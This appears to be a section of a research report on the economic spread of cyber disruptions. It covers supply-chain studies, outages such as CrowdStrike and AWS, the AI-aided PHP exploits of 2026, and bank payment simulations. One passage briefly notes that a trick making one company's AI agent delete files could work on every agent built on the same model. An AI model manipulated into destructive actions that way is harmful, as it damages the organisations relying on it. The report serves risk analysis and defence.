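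In the three quarters after a disaster, the sales growth of suppliers in the area fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. Their customers' growth later fell by 2 to 3 points, even though these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of what the customers spent on producing their goods. A calculation in the spirit of Hulten's rule would multiply that 2.5% by a 4% fall in the suppliers' sales and predict a loss of 0.1%. If the customers had needed all their inputs in fixed proportions, they would have lost up to 4%. Their actual loss was much closer to 4% than to 0.1%.

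The harm to customers depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat treated suppliers as hard to replace if they made specialised goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. When a disaster hit one of these suppliers, its customers' sales growth fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the effect for ordinary suppliers was small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, because a manufacturer that lacks one part has less use for the rest.

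For every $1 of sales that suppliers lost, customers in the sample lost $2.40. Customers' sales growth did not rise above its usual rate afterwards, and their share prices fell by about 1%, so the sales appear to have been lost, not just delayed. The study does not measure how much of the lost business went to competitors. On VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat say their results plausibly extend to other disruptions at single firms, such as strikes. A cyberattack that stops one supplier seems to be the same kind of disruption.

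The earthquake that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 makes it possible to estimate how a shutdown affects a whole economy. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) had records of who traded with whom for about half of all Japanese firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth fell by 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives an expected fall in national growth of 0.1 percentage points.

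| Relationship to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

Carvalho and colleagues combined these findings with a model of the economy and estimated that the disaster reduced GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year, compared with 0.21 points if the disaster area had had no trading links with the rest of Japan. The links therefore more than doubled the loss. This ratio is a better guide to national losses than NotPetya's fourfold ratio because it is based on GDP. However, it depends on the model and on an assumption that the disaster destroyed about a third of the capital of firms in the area.

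Unlike NotPetya's effects, the earthquake's effects spread to both suppliers and customers and reached firms several steps away. One likely reason is that the earthquake did far more lasting damage than malware that companies could remove within weeks. Another is that the Japanese study covered hundreds of thousands of firms, so it could detect effects too small to show up in a sample of 233 customers.

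A fall of 2 to 4 points is small for a single firm, whose sales commonly vary by much more from year to year. Carvalho and colleagues explain that the fall matters nationally because so many firms suffer it at once.

### How quickly firms find substitutes

Companies may be more adaptable than this account suggests. They keep spare stock, redesign products and call other suppliers, and online trade has made that easier. The studies partly support this view. NotPetya did no measurable harm to customers with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry, and disasters at ordinary suppliers did little harm to their customers.

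Baqaee and Farhi draw a similar distinction between firms and industries. An economy absorbs the loss of one firm better than Hulten's rule suggests because other firms in the same industry usually make close substitutes, but a whole industry is much harder to replace.

Production may also be more flexible in some economies than in others. In *The elastic origins of tail asymmetry*, Nakano and Nishimura (2021) estimated elasticities for 100 Japanese industries and found that production was more flexible overall than Hulten's rule assumes, whereas earlier work had found it less flexible in the United States. But their data compare the structure of the Japanese economy in different years, so they provide little evidence of how much a factory can adjust within a week.

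The different lengths of time studied seem to explain much of the disagreement. Carvalho and colleagues compare their one-year estimate with two others. A study of the American branches of Japanese companies after the earthquake measured substitution over one quarter, and a study of Indian factories measured it over seven years. The last column below applies each elasticity to the earlier example, where 80% of an input with a 1% share disappears.

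| Time to adjust | Estimated elasticity between inputs | Fall in output while the shortage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.20 to 0.62 | 2.7% to 39% |
| One year | 1.18 | 1.4% |
| Seven years | 4.7 to 8 | 0.9% |

The studies cover different countries and define inputs differently, so part of the pattern may have other causes. Still, Elliott and Jackson's model predicts the same pattern, and it fits common sense, since companies have mostly found another source after a year. *Supply Chain Disruptions*, an early version of the Japanese study, also found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links.

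Most cyber shutdowns last much less than a year, so the one-quarter estimates fit them best. Those estimates put the loss from the same shortage between 2.7% and 39%. The elasticity is probably even lower for a stoppage of a few days, although stocks of goods can mask the shortage for a while. None of the estimates covers cloud hosting, sign-in services or AI models, and customers have no stocks of these.

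## Shared software and services that fail for everyone at once

In a shared failure, many firms stop at once because they depend on the same software or service. This can happen even to firms that don't trade with each other, such as a bakery and a bank. Harm usually travels more slowly along a supply chain, because a firm can use up its stocks before a missing delivery stops it. The NotPetya cyberattack did no measurable harm to customers of the firms it hit that had at least five suppliers in the victim's industry. But five suppliers offer little protection if they all run on the same software and it breaks.

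A single incident can cause both a shared failure and losses that spread through trade. NotPetya began in tax software that most companies operating in Ukraine used, and it then hurt customers abroad who bought from the companies it hit.

### One supplier or a thousand

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of shutting down for a week, an average of ten will shut down each year, whether they fail independently or all at once.

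The average loss of output is larger when firms stop together, because competitors can make up less of it. The table's assumption is that the economy makes up 80% of the lost output if about ten firms stop, 50% if 500 stop and 20% if all 1,000 do.

| Arrangement | Average halts per year | A very bad year | Average yearly loss, in weeks of one firm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm has its own system | 10 | 25 firms stop (less than once in 10,000 years) | 2 |
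| Two suppliers with 500 firms each | 10 | 500 firms stop (about once in 50 years) | 5 |
| One supplier for all | 10 | 1,000 firms stop (once in 100 years) | 8 |

With two suppliers, all 1,000 firms would stop together only once in 10,000 years, provided the suppliers do not depend on the same component.

The table also assumes that a shared supplier fails as often as a single firm's own computers. This probably understates the supplier's reliability, since a large cloud company has better engineers than a small business. If the single supplier fails once in 500 years instead of once in 100, the average loss drops to 1.6 weeks, less than when every firm runs its own system. The two average losses are equal when the supplier is four times as reliable as the firms. Sharing can therefore lower the average loss while making the worst year far worse. A firm choosing a supplier has little reason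 to consider the total loss in the worst year, because it bears only its own part.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. *Global Tech Outage Demonstrates Need for Resiliency in Software Systems* (Kolkman and York, 2024) describes hospitals cancelling operations and payment systems failing the same day. 4S, a society of researchers who study science and technology, lists pharmacies, train companies, banks and television channels among the organisations that could not operate. The outage involved no attacker, and AI had no known part in it.

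The update crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to TechStory. That was less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but large organisations owned a disproportionate number of the crashed devices. Some customers found substitutes. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that the airline Eurowings told people travelling within Germany to book train tickets and claim the money back.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,200 people. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover,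 cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million.

In the best-known estimate, Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put the update's cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix modelled these losses within days instead of adding up what the companies later reported, and it left out smaller firms, public bodies and the rest of the world. The worldwide cost must have been higher, though the lost output may have been lower than this figure if companies made up much of the work later. The $5.4 billion is about 0.02% of American GDP, which grew at an annual rate of around 3% that quarter.

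### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services rents out computing power and storage, and thousands of companies run their websites and internal programs on it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at its data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted many of these companies at once.

The fault was in DNS, the internet's address book, which programs use to find each other. Two automated processes updated the address of a widely used database at nearly the same time, and the order of their steps left the entry empty. The database still worked, but other programs could no longer find it. Engineers restored the entry within about three hours. Meanwhile, Amazon's control systems had lost track of many physical machines, and rebuilding those records and clearing the backlog took until the afternoon. The disruption lasted about 15 hours.

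CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. The top of that range is about 15 times the bottom, which suggests how uncertain the estimate was. Insured losses are only part of the total, because many policies pay nothing for the first several hours of an outage.

Amazon's customers recovered faster than CrowdStrike's mainly because Amazon's engineers could fix the fault centrally, and most customers then came back online without doing anything. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of machines themselves. When every customer has to make its own repairs, a shared failure is much more dangerous than the number of affected companies would suggest, especially if they all need the same technicians.

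### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In both of those cases a supplier broke its own service. A shared flaw can also let attackers break into many organisations at once. In October 2026, AI found such a flaw in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites.

In this case, AI mattered most for turning known bugs into working exploits. Researchers had noticed the underlying PHP bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them (Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026)). Earlier in 2026, the security startup Calif used AI to build exploits that let an attacker take full control of a web server. The security company Wiz, one of several credited with finding the flaws, said the attack required a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage (Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026)).

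Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. Over the following months, the foundation and its partners got fixes to the largest web hosts so they could protect a large share of websites before the flaws became public. Everyone involved agreed to an embargo, a promise to keep the details secret until the public release, which the foundation planned for 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

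The secret began to leak in the last few days. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account by Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Lorenc's team that something was coming in PHP. That night the team told a leading AI model little more than to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and it found the same flaw. Amazon detected attacks as early as 17 October.

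On 20 October, PHP's security team announced that it would fix two critical flaws the next day, but didn't describe them. The fix got out more than six hours early because Lorenc decided to ship repaired versions during the night. He later apologised for the stress this caused PHP's maintainers. Early release protects anyone who installs the fix at once, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers sooner.

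Many website owners decided not to wait. The discussion site 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the art site Fur Affinity went offline. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that Nintendo and several governments also took services down. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) counts dozens of sites taken offline instead of hundreds. *AI Vulnerability Surge Forces PHP Outages, Business Delays* (Daly, 2026) puts the figure at 70% of all websites, probably confusing it with the share of websites that use PHP. The 70% figure could only be right if it includes restarts lasting a few seconds.

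Precautionary shutdowns are also a small shared failure, because thousands of owners have the same reason to close on the same day. But owners can choose when to shut down, and they know their data are intact when they reopen. They may have to bear the cost themselves. An MIT researcher told Daly that insurance generally does not cover a shutdown for a routine patch, though a specially worded policy may cover one for a documented, imminent threat.

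The mass break-ins that many experts had expected did not follow. Whittaker, who had expected them too, wrote on 30 October that there had been no initial wave.

### Good preparation or good luck

Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held, while Mowshowitz describes it as broken. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish security company Detectify, told Greig that the flaws became public before the fix did, so attackers and defenders started at the same time.

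These accounts mostly concern different parts of the secret. The technical details stayed out of public view for months. A day before the release, PHP's own team chose to reveal that the flaws existed, and the repaired code became public some hours before the planned time. An embargo that fails only in its last few hours has still achieved most of its purpose if the biggest hosts used the preceding months to prepare.

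One large host can protect many websites at once. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many sites, could block known forms of the attack before their owners had installed anything, and this is the best evidence that the system worked. According to Krebs on Security, Cloudflare switched on its protective rules at 3:02 UTC on 21 October, about 11 hours before the planned release.

But preparation cannot explain everything, because some attackers had a working method at least four days before the release. Whittaker suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. OpenAI, which helped with the research, said that to its knowledge AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This is compatible with Amazon's observation, since the researchers had a head start of months, which ran out before most websites had a fix.

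Jardim estimates that roughly half of all PHP websites run versions too old to receive the patch. Whittaker notes that those sites were partly protected because the flaws were hard to exploit. On the day of the release, the security company watchTowr was already seeing attackers try tools they had written with AI, but none of the attempts succeeded.

Preparation probably protected the large hosts, and the difficulty of the exploit probably protected many of the rest. Difficulty is the less reliable protection, because AI is making difficult exploits easier. AI also threatens the embargo, which can keep a flaw secret for months only if nobody else finds it. Lorenc's team found this one in a night. The team had a valuable hint, because it knew there was something to find in PHP. An attacker without that hint would have had to search many other programs too, but such searches are getting cheap.

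The people who maintain shared software may not be able to keep up with bug reports. The PHP Foundation told Reuters that reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same. Its director said it had one full-time staff member. Millions of companies use PHP for free, so each can leave the others to pay for maintenance.

### The outages of November 2026

Less than a month later, a series of failures hit large American organisations within six days. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what was known about nine of them. Goldstein (2026), a former Pentagon official, points out in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Fortune, 3 December) that the organisations attributed none of the failures to an attack, and blames routine work on live systems.

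| Organisation and date | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Email and other office tools failed for almost 24 hours | Hidden defect in network servers |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Flights across the US could not take off for over four hours | Overloaded network, possibly because of a new router |
| Workday, 13 November | Payroll and timekeeping services failed | Backup systems wrote to live databases |
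| Anthropic, 13 November | Claude returned errors | Unknown |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Departures stopped for about 1.5 hours | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Some transfers between banks were late | Software bug |
| National Security Agency, 17 November | Classified internal network slowed or failed | Patch for the PHP flaws |
| Apple, 17 November | App Store, Apple Pay and iCloud had problems | Internal update |
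| Marriott, 17 November | Customers had trouble signing in | Unknown |

Microsoft's failure was the largest. According to Microsoft (2026), the defect made servers unresponsive under heavy load and affected a Windows configuration that only the company's email service used. Three ordinary events exposed it on 12 November: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams chat program onto the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. This is normally sensible, but when the remaining servers have the same defect, the extra load can make them fail too.

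The aviation failure had the most visible effects. The FAA stopped flights as a precaution after a technical problem at about 3:30 p.m., according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day (EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026)). If each flight had 100 passengers who each lost eight hours, valued at $40 an hour, the cancellations cost them about $400 million. Most of that loss would not appear in GDP.

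### Was it a coincidence?

According to *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026), Americans filed 6.4 million reports in the seven days to 17 November on Downdetector, a site where people report apps and websites that have stopped working. That was four times the usual number, but Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, Ookla, thinks the timing was mostly coincidence.

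Giles's figures support his claim. Downdetector defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 American reports for one company in a day. It records slightly more than one a week on average, but that week had four. If large outages happen independently at a rate of 1.1 a week, about 2.6% of weeks will have four or more, which is a little more than one week a year. Two other weeks in the previous twelve months had more than four. Giles adds that, leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in the American and British data have become less common since about 2022.

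Downdetector measures complaints, which don't identify the cause of an outage. Its data would not reveal a shared cause behind several outages of ordinary size, and they don't cover internal government networks. On 17 November it flagged 67 American services, the most of any day that year, compared with 16 on a typical day. People sometimes blame one service for another's failure, so there were probably fewer than 67 separate faults.

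### What AI had to do with it

The outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) has the clearest link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency's systems had trouble restarting after it patched the PHP flaws (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). AI had helped researchers find out how to exploit PHP, which made patching urgent, and the patch disrupted the network. The outage therefore counts as AI-driven, though the NSA might have prevented it with more testing.

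The evidence about the banks is weaker. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked both the NSA and the banking outages to botched patches. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report, based on unnamed sources, that Wall Street executives had told Congress much the same. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, then said publicly that real-time AI security upgrades had caused the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

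JPMorgan Chase described its own problem only as a software bug and has not said whether the bug arrived with a security patch. Hochstein, writing before Moynihan's remarks, found explicit reporting of patching work only for the NSA. Moynihan's statement strengthens the case that patching was involved in the banks' problems in general, but it does not show which change broke which system. Tangermann's headline goes much too far, since the underlying claim is only that people hurried to install patches.

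Microsoft denied that AI or AI agents caused its outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the defect came with a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing over the summer, and that the company has not said what the fix was for. The aviation, Workday and Apple failures each have a reported cause with no known connection to AI. AI was therefore probably involved in some of the November outages, through rushed patches, but not in the two that disrupted the most people.

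### Many companies and few AI suppliers

AI could make shared failures more common if many companies rely on the same few models. Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together already received almost 90% of what companies spent on access to language models. That estimate deserves some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and market shares may have shifted since then.

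Hochstein records two sets of errors at the AI supplier Anthropic on 13 November, which affected its chat service, its programming tool and the connection that other companies use to build Claude into their products. A fault at one AI supplier can therefore stop other companies' products, even when their customers have never heard of the supplier. Microsoft's outage also took down its AI assistant, Copilot, so staff who had lost their email could not use Copilot to work around the problem.

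A company that uses several AI suppliers may still depend on one cloud company if those suppliers all run on it. The AI search service Perplexity went down during an outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, although the fault had nothing to do with AI.

Switching to another AI model is usually easier than moving a whole business to another cloud, and some programs already switch automatically. This works well when only a few customers need to move. If a supplier with 40% of the market failed, the others would have to handle two thirds more requests than usual to replace it. To do that, they would need to keep many chips idle in normal times, which is expensive.

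Companies that use the same model may also share its weaknesses, even when the model is running normally. If an attacker finds a way to trick one company's AI agent into deleting files, the same trick may work on every other agent built on that model. This follows from how the agents work, but none of the outages described here happened this way.

AI outages so far seem to have done modest damage compared with failures of email, cloud services or operating systems, probably because most companies can still do their work without AI for a day.

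### Changes that reach live systems before anyone has checked them

The other danger is that AI finds flaws and writes code so quickly that people may install the code before they know what it will break.

The number of security fixes has grown. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, according to Goldstein. Daly reports that Oracle, which makes business software, listed 1,209 in one update in October. The main public catalogue of vulnerabilities has issued about 350,000 notices since 1999, and one researcher expects it to issue 100,000 in 2026.

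Suppose a company installs 50 updates a month and each has a 0.2% chance of stopping an important system. The chance of at least one outage each month is then about 10%. With 250 updates, it rises to 39%. If staff test each update less because there are more of them, and the risk per update doubles to 0.4%, the chance reaches 63%.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to fully test every update, because there are so many updates and attackers can exploit known flaws. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes some of the recent outages to a "deluge of patches". Arora sells security products, but Steinhauer's description fits what happened at the NSA.

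Installing patches quickly also makes companies more likely to fail at the same time. Goldstein recalls that, as a technology executive, he used to let patches "bake in", waiting while others found out whether they broke anything. If 1% of companies install a faulty update first and the rest wait a week, it stops only that 1%, but if everyone installs it on the first day, it stops them all. Companies can no longer wait safely, because attackers may have an exploit within a day, and this pressure can lead many of them to install a faulty update at once.

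Evidence about code written by AI is thinner. Google's DORA group, which surveys software teams every year, found in 2024 that teams using more AI had less stable releases, meaning their changes more often failed or needed urgent repair. In 2025 it found that AI use was associated with faster releases but still with less stability. These are correlations from surveys, and the tools have improved a lot since. Goldstein cites a 2026 KPMG survey in which 62% of American technology leaders said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas including security. That survey did not isolate the effect of AI.

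The number of large outages has fallen since 2022 while AI coding tools have spread, which is some evidence against the tools strongly increasing outages. AI can also help people check their work. When the PHP flaws became public, the Internet Archive used Claude to write fixes for its older versions of PHP, and used other models to run simulated attacks before deploying the fixes. It was back online within a day.

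Steinhauer expects the flood of patches to peak and then recede as companies fix the underlying problems. That is plausible for old flaws, since each needs fixing only once. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Until that changes, companies will have to choose between installing untested patches and leaving known flaws open.

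## Payments, banks and the supply of credit

A failure at a bank can stop companies from trading even when their own computers work, because almost every sale ends with a payment. On 20 October 2026, a fault at Google Cloud in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the banking app Revolut, along with services at several other financial firms. *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech from that month on the website of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), cites the case. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial regulators.

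Most payment failures do little more than delay purchases, because people use another card or come back the next day. The greater danger to growth is a fall in bank lending.

### From a stopped payment to a cancelled investment

Banks pay each other with reserves, the money they keep in accounts at the central bank. A bank relies on the payments it receives in the morning to fund the ones it sends in the afternoon. If one large bank cannot send payments, others run short of reserves even though nothing is wrong with their computers, and they may delay their own payments. If worried depositors also withdraw their money, banks have to borrow, sell assets or make fewer loans. A firm that cannot get a loan may cancel an order for a new machine and so produce less for years after the banks are working again.

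The last steps depend largely on whether banks have lost money or only had payments delayed. Losses reduce a bank's capital, which is its owners' stake, but a payment that arrives a day late does not reduce anyone's capital. Suppose a bank keeps capital equal to 8% of its loans, and a cyberattack costs it $2.5 billion. Extreme cyber losses have grown to that size, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Rising Cyber Threats Pose Serious Concerns for Financial Stability* (2024). If the bank cannot raise new capital, it has to cut its lending by $2.5 billion ÷ 0.08, or about $31 billion, to get back to 8%. This would hurt its borrowers, but it is only about 0.2% of the roughly $13 trillion that American banks have lent, and other banks would take on some of the customers.

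Working banks also soften the damage from attacks on other companies. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the victims' customers drew on their credit lines and kept investing. They could not have done so if the same malware had stopped their banks.

### A simulated attack on a large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, used payment records from Fedwire to estimate how far the first effects of a cyber incident could reach. Fedwire is the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. In 2018 it carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and five banks sent close to half of that.

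In the simulation, an attack prevents one of these five banks from sending payments for a full day. The bank still receives payments, so it accumulates reserves that other banks were counting on. All other banks make the same payments they made on the real day. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. For example, a bank whose reserves average $10 billion with a standard deviation of $0.5 billion is impaired below $9 billion.

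On average, 6% of banks become impaired, but they include some of the largest and hold 38% of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average at 31% of the network in the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system*. Impairment is much milder than failure, though. The bank in the example would still have almost $9 billion and could keep making payments.

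The researchers then let banks hoard cash by having each bank stop sending payments for the rest of the day once its outflows exceed its inflows by more than they ever did in 2018. Hoarding barely changes the number of impaired banks, because a bank that stops paying protects its own reserves but reduces those of other banks. But many more payments fail to go through. Including those from the attacked bank, the missing payments total more than 2.5 times daily GDP.

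That comparison overstates the disruption. Fedwire's daily payments total about 34 times daily GDP, because the same money changes hands many times and much of it pays for financial assets. The missing payments are therefore about 7% of a normal day's total. Most of them are transfers between banks, which may be easier to postpone than a company's payment to its supplier.

If the attack continues, the total shortfall of reserves grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. An attacker who knew the whole network's payment patterns could choose a day when the attack would do about 63% more damage than on an average day. Few attackers could get that knowledge today, but AI might help an intruder extract it from a bank's records.

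The simulation also covers an attack on a technology supplier that several large and medium-sized banks share. If all the supplier's customers lose the ability to make payments at the same time, banks holding 60% of assets become impaired. Kosse and Lu ran similar simulations for Canada in *Transmission of cyber risk through the Canadian wholesale payment system* and found that an attack can quickly become systemic, depending on which banks it hits, how many, and at what time of day.

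### A real attack on a supplier to banks

An attack of this kind has happened on a smaller scale. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) used confidential data to follow a multi-day attack on a company that provided basic banking services to more than 50 American banks and credit unions. They do not disclose the company's name or the dates of the attack. When the company discovered the intruder, it took its systems offline, and its customers lost their usual connection to Fedwire.

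The banks could still send payments through a website or by telephone, usually with a limit of three payments per call. Some struggled to switch, and on the first day only 74% of the banks sent any payment, compared with 93% on a normal day. The table shows how much less they sent than banks that did not use the supplier.

| Stage of the attack | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value of payments |
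|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

The affected banks normally sent only 0.7% of the money that moved through Fedwire. The attack stopped 0.32% of the total on the first day, and it would have stopped the full 0.7% if the banks had been unable to use the website and the telephone. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the banks gave priority to larger payments later in the day.

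The attack still affected other banks. About 60% of the banks that received Fedwire payments normally got some of their money from the affected banks, on average 15% of it. To cover the shortfall, the very largest drew on their own reserves, while somewhat smaller ones borrowed reserves overnight from other banks. Small banks with few reserves became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to sound banks against collateral. The increase in likelihood was tiny, at most 0.04 percentage points for each extra percentage point of a bank's receipts that normally came from affected banks.

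The disruption barely spread any further. These banks sent slightly less than usual on the first day, but the drop was not statistically significant once Kotidis and Schreft counted evening payments. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) conclude in the *Journal of Finance* version that the contingency plans of the banks and their supplier cut the effect by more than half.

This is the best evidence that banks can contain an attack, but the conditions were favourable. Each of the five banks in the simulation sends about 10% of Fedwire payments on average, about 14 times as much as all the supplier's customers combined. The largest banks did not use the supplier, so they could keep sending payments. The study also does not examine whether the shock affected loans to companies.

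### Do depositors leave after an attack?

The IMF found in its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that no significant "cyber run" had yet occurred. Smaller American banks had modest deposit outflows after attacks, and the money was somewhat slow to return.

Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest bank in the United States, collapsed within days in March 2023 in a run by depositors, according to *The US Banking Sector since the March 2023 Turmoil* (2024). The bank had made large losses on its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers who withdrew their money early avoided a possible loss.

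A cyberattack gives depositors less reason to rush to withdraw their money than fear of insolvency does. Stolen customer data do not make a bank insolvent, and deposit insurance still applies. Eisenbach and colleagues add that if an attack prevents a bank from paying anyone, customers gain nothing by trying to withdraw first. But they warn that customers may withdraw from the parts of the bank that still work, or from other banks they fear the attacker has also reached.

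An attack may even leave a bank safer. Cuadros-Solas, Chiarella and colleagues found in *Cyberattacks, Banking Stability and the Value of Supervisory Strictness* (2026) that shares in previously attacked banks did better than those in other banks during the 2023 crisis. They suggest that supervisors had been stricter with the attacked banks, which were less exposed to the weaknesses behind the turmoil.

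All of this evidence comes from attacks that left most of the banking system working, so it is little help in predicting what depositors would do if several large banks went offline together for a week.

### The official warnings of 2026

The IMF's main worry about AI is that a shared flaw could take several banks offline together. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the scale on which AI can carry out familiar attacks matters more than new kinds of attack. Banks run on the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source code, so one new flaw can expose many of them at once.

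The scale of an incident matters especially in banking because banks that are short of reserves normally borrow from banks with plenty, as happened in the attack on the technology supplier. If the likely lenders are also offline, a bank that is short can turn only to the central bank.

Adrian and colleagues also cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, 65% less than a year earlier. They conclude that banks should assume some attacks will succeed and should divide their networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything. They worry most about poorer countries, whose banks use much of the same software but have fewer people to defend it.

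Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, gave a similar warning in an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. In his view, the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence in markets as a whole (FSB, 2026). He sees the heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers as a particular danger (Vasques, 2026), and adds that weak defences in one country can harm others.

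Martin (2026) presents cyber risk from AI as the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system, whereas the FSB's press release (2026) describes it as the most immediate of the risks from advanced AI. The press release also lists older dangers, including weak government bond markets, high share prices and investors' growing use of borrowed money. Martin notes that attackers had not yet widely exploited the wave of newly disclosed software flaws.

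Both warnings describe how a crisis could happen but are little help in judging how likely it is. The mechanism is sound, since shared software has already failed for many firms at once, but it is less certain that such a failure would lead to a financial crisis.

### Could a cyberattack start a financial crisis?

A solvent bank that cannot operate still has good assets, so a central bank can lend against them until the bank's computers work again. If the bank were insolvent, it would owe more than it owns, and somebody would have to bear the loss.

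In November 1985, a software failure stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers and collecting their money, while it still had to pay for the bonds that kept arriving. The Federal Reserve lent it about $23 billion overnight, and the bank repaid the loan once it had fixed the fault. The interest came to about $5 million.

In the simulated attack, the attacked bank has too much cash and the banks waiting for its payments have too little, so the central bank would lend mainly to them. A $1 trillion shortfall is large, but the Federal Reserve can create reserves, and it expanded its balance sheet by about $2 trillion in five weeks in spring 2020. The 12 most important American banks may also hold enough liquid assets of their own to survive a run by large investors during a severe cyberattack, according to earlier work by Duffie and Younger that Kotidis and Schreft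 cite.

Central bank loans can replace missing reserves at other banks, but they do not let the attacked bank's customers pay their staff. The central bank's own systems also have to work. KnowBe4's *Cyber Attacks Could Cause Global Bank Runs* quotes the IMF on a December 2023 attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho, which prevented the country's banks from making payments through the national system. Adrian and colleagues mention accidental failures of the euro area's main payment system in 2025 and the Bank of England's in 2023.

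An attack is more dangerous if banks are already weak. In a simulation by Eisenbach and colleagues, banks with less stable funding were more likely to become impaired. If a bank with large hidden losses went offline, depositors might reasonably suspect that the reported technical problem was an excuse. An attack in March 2023, when depositors were already running on a few banks, could have made the run much larger.

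A cyberattack alone is therefore unlikely to cause a financial crisis if banks are sound, their records are intact and they can resume payments within days. It could plausibly trigger a crisis that was already close, or make one worse.

The effect on growth would depend on how far lending and investment fell. American business investment is about 14% of GDP. If a credit squeeze cut it by a tenth for a year, spending would fall by 1.4% of GDP, or about $430 billion, and the stock of business capital would be about 1.2% smaller than it would have been. Output would be about 0.4% lower until firms made up the lost investment, assuming each 1% of capital adds about a third of a percent to output. This would lower the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate, and it would last much longer than the outage. Past banking crises have often cost far more, but they began with large losses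 on loans.

### When nobody knows who owns what

Lending against good assets works only if lenders can tell which assets are good. An attacker who changes a bank's records, instead of locking them, makes it harder to tell whether the bank is insolvent or just unable to operate.

The chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with large failing banks, described the problem in the October speech. Suppose depositors are withdrawing money from a bank whose data are unreliable. If the authorities wait for better data, the bank may get weaker. If they act at once, they may close a sound bank or support a failing one.

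Backups may not be enough to restore a bank's records after an intruder alters account balances. Eisenbach and colleagues cite an IBM study in which financial firms took more than half a year on average to notice a breach. Backups made between the change and its discovery would contain the false balances too. The bank would have to find the last clean copy and rebuild every later transaction from other sources. Meanwhile it would probably stop sending payments, because Fedwire payments are final and a mistaken one may be hard to recover.

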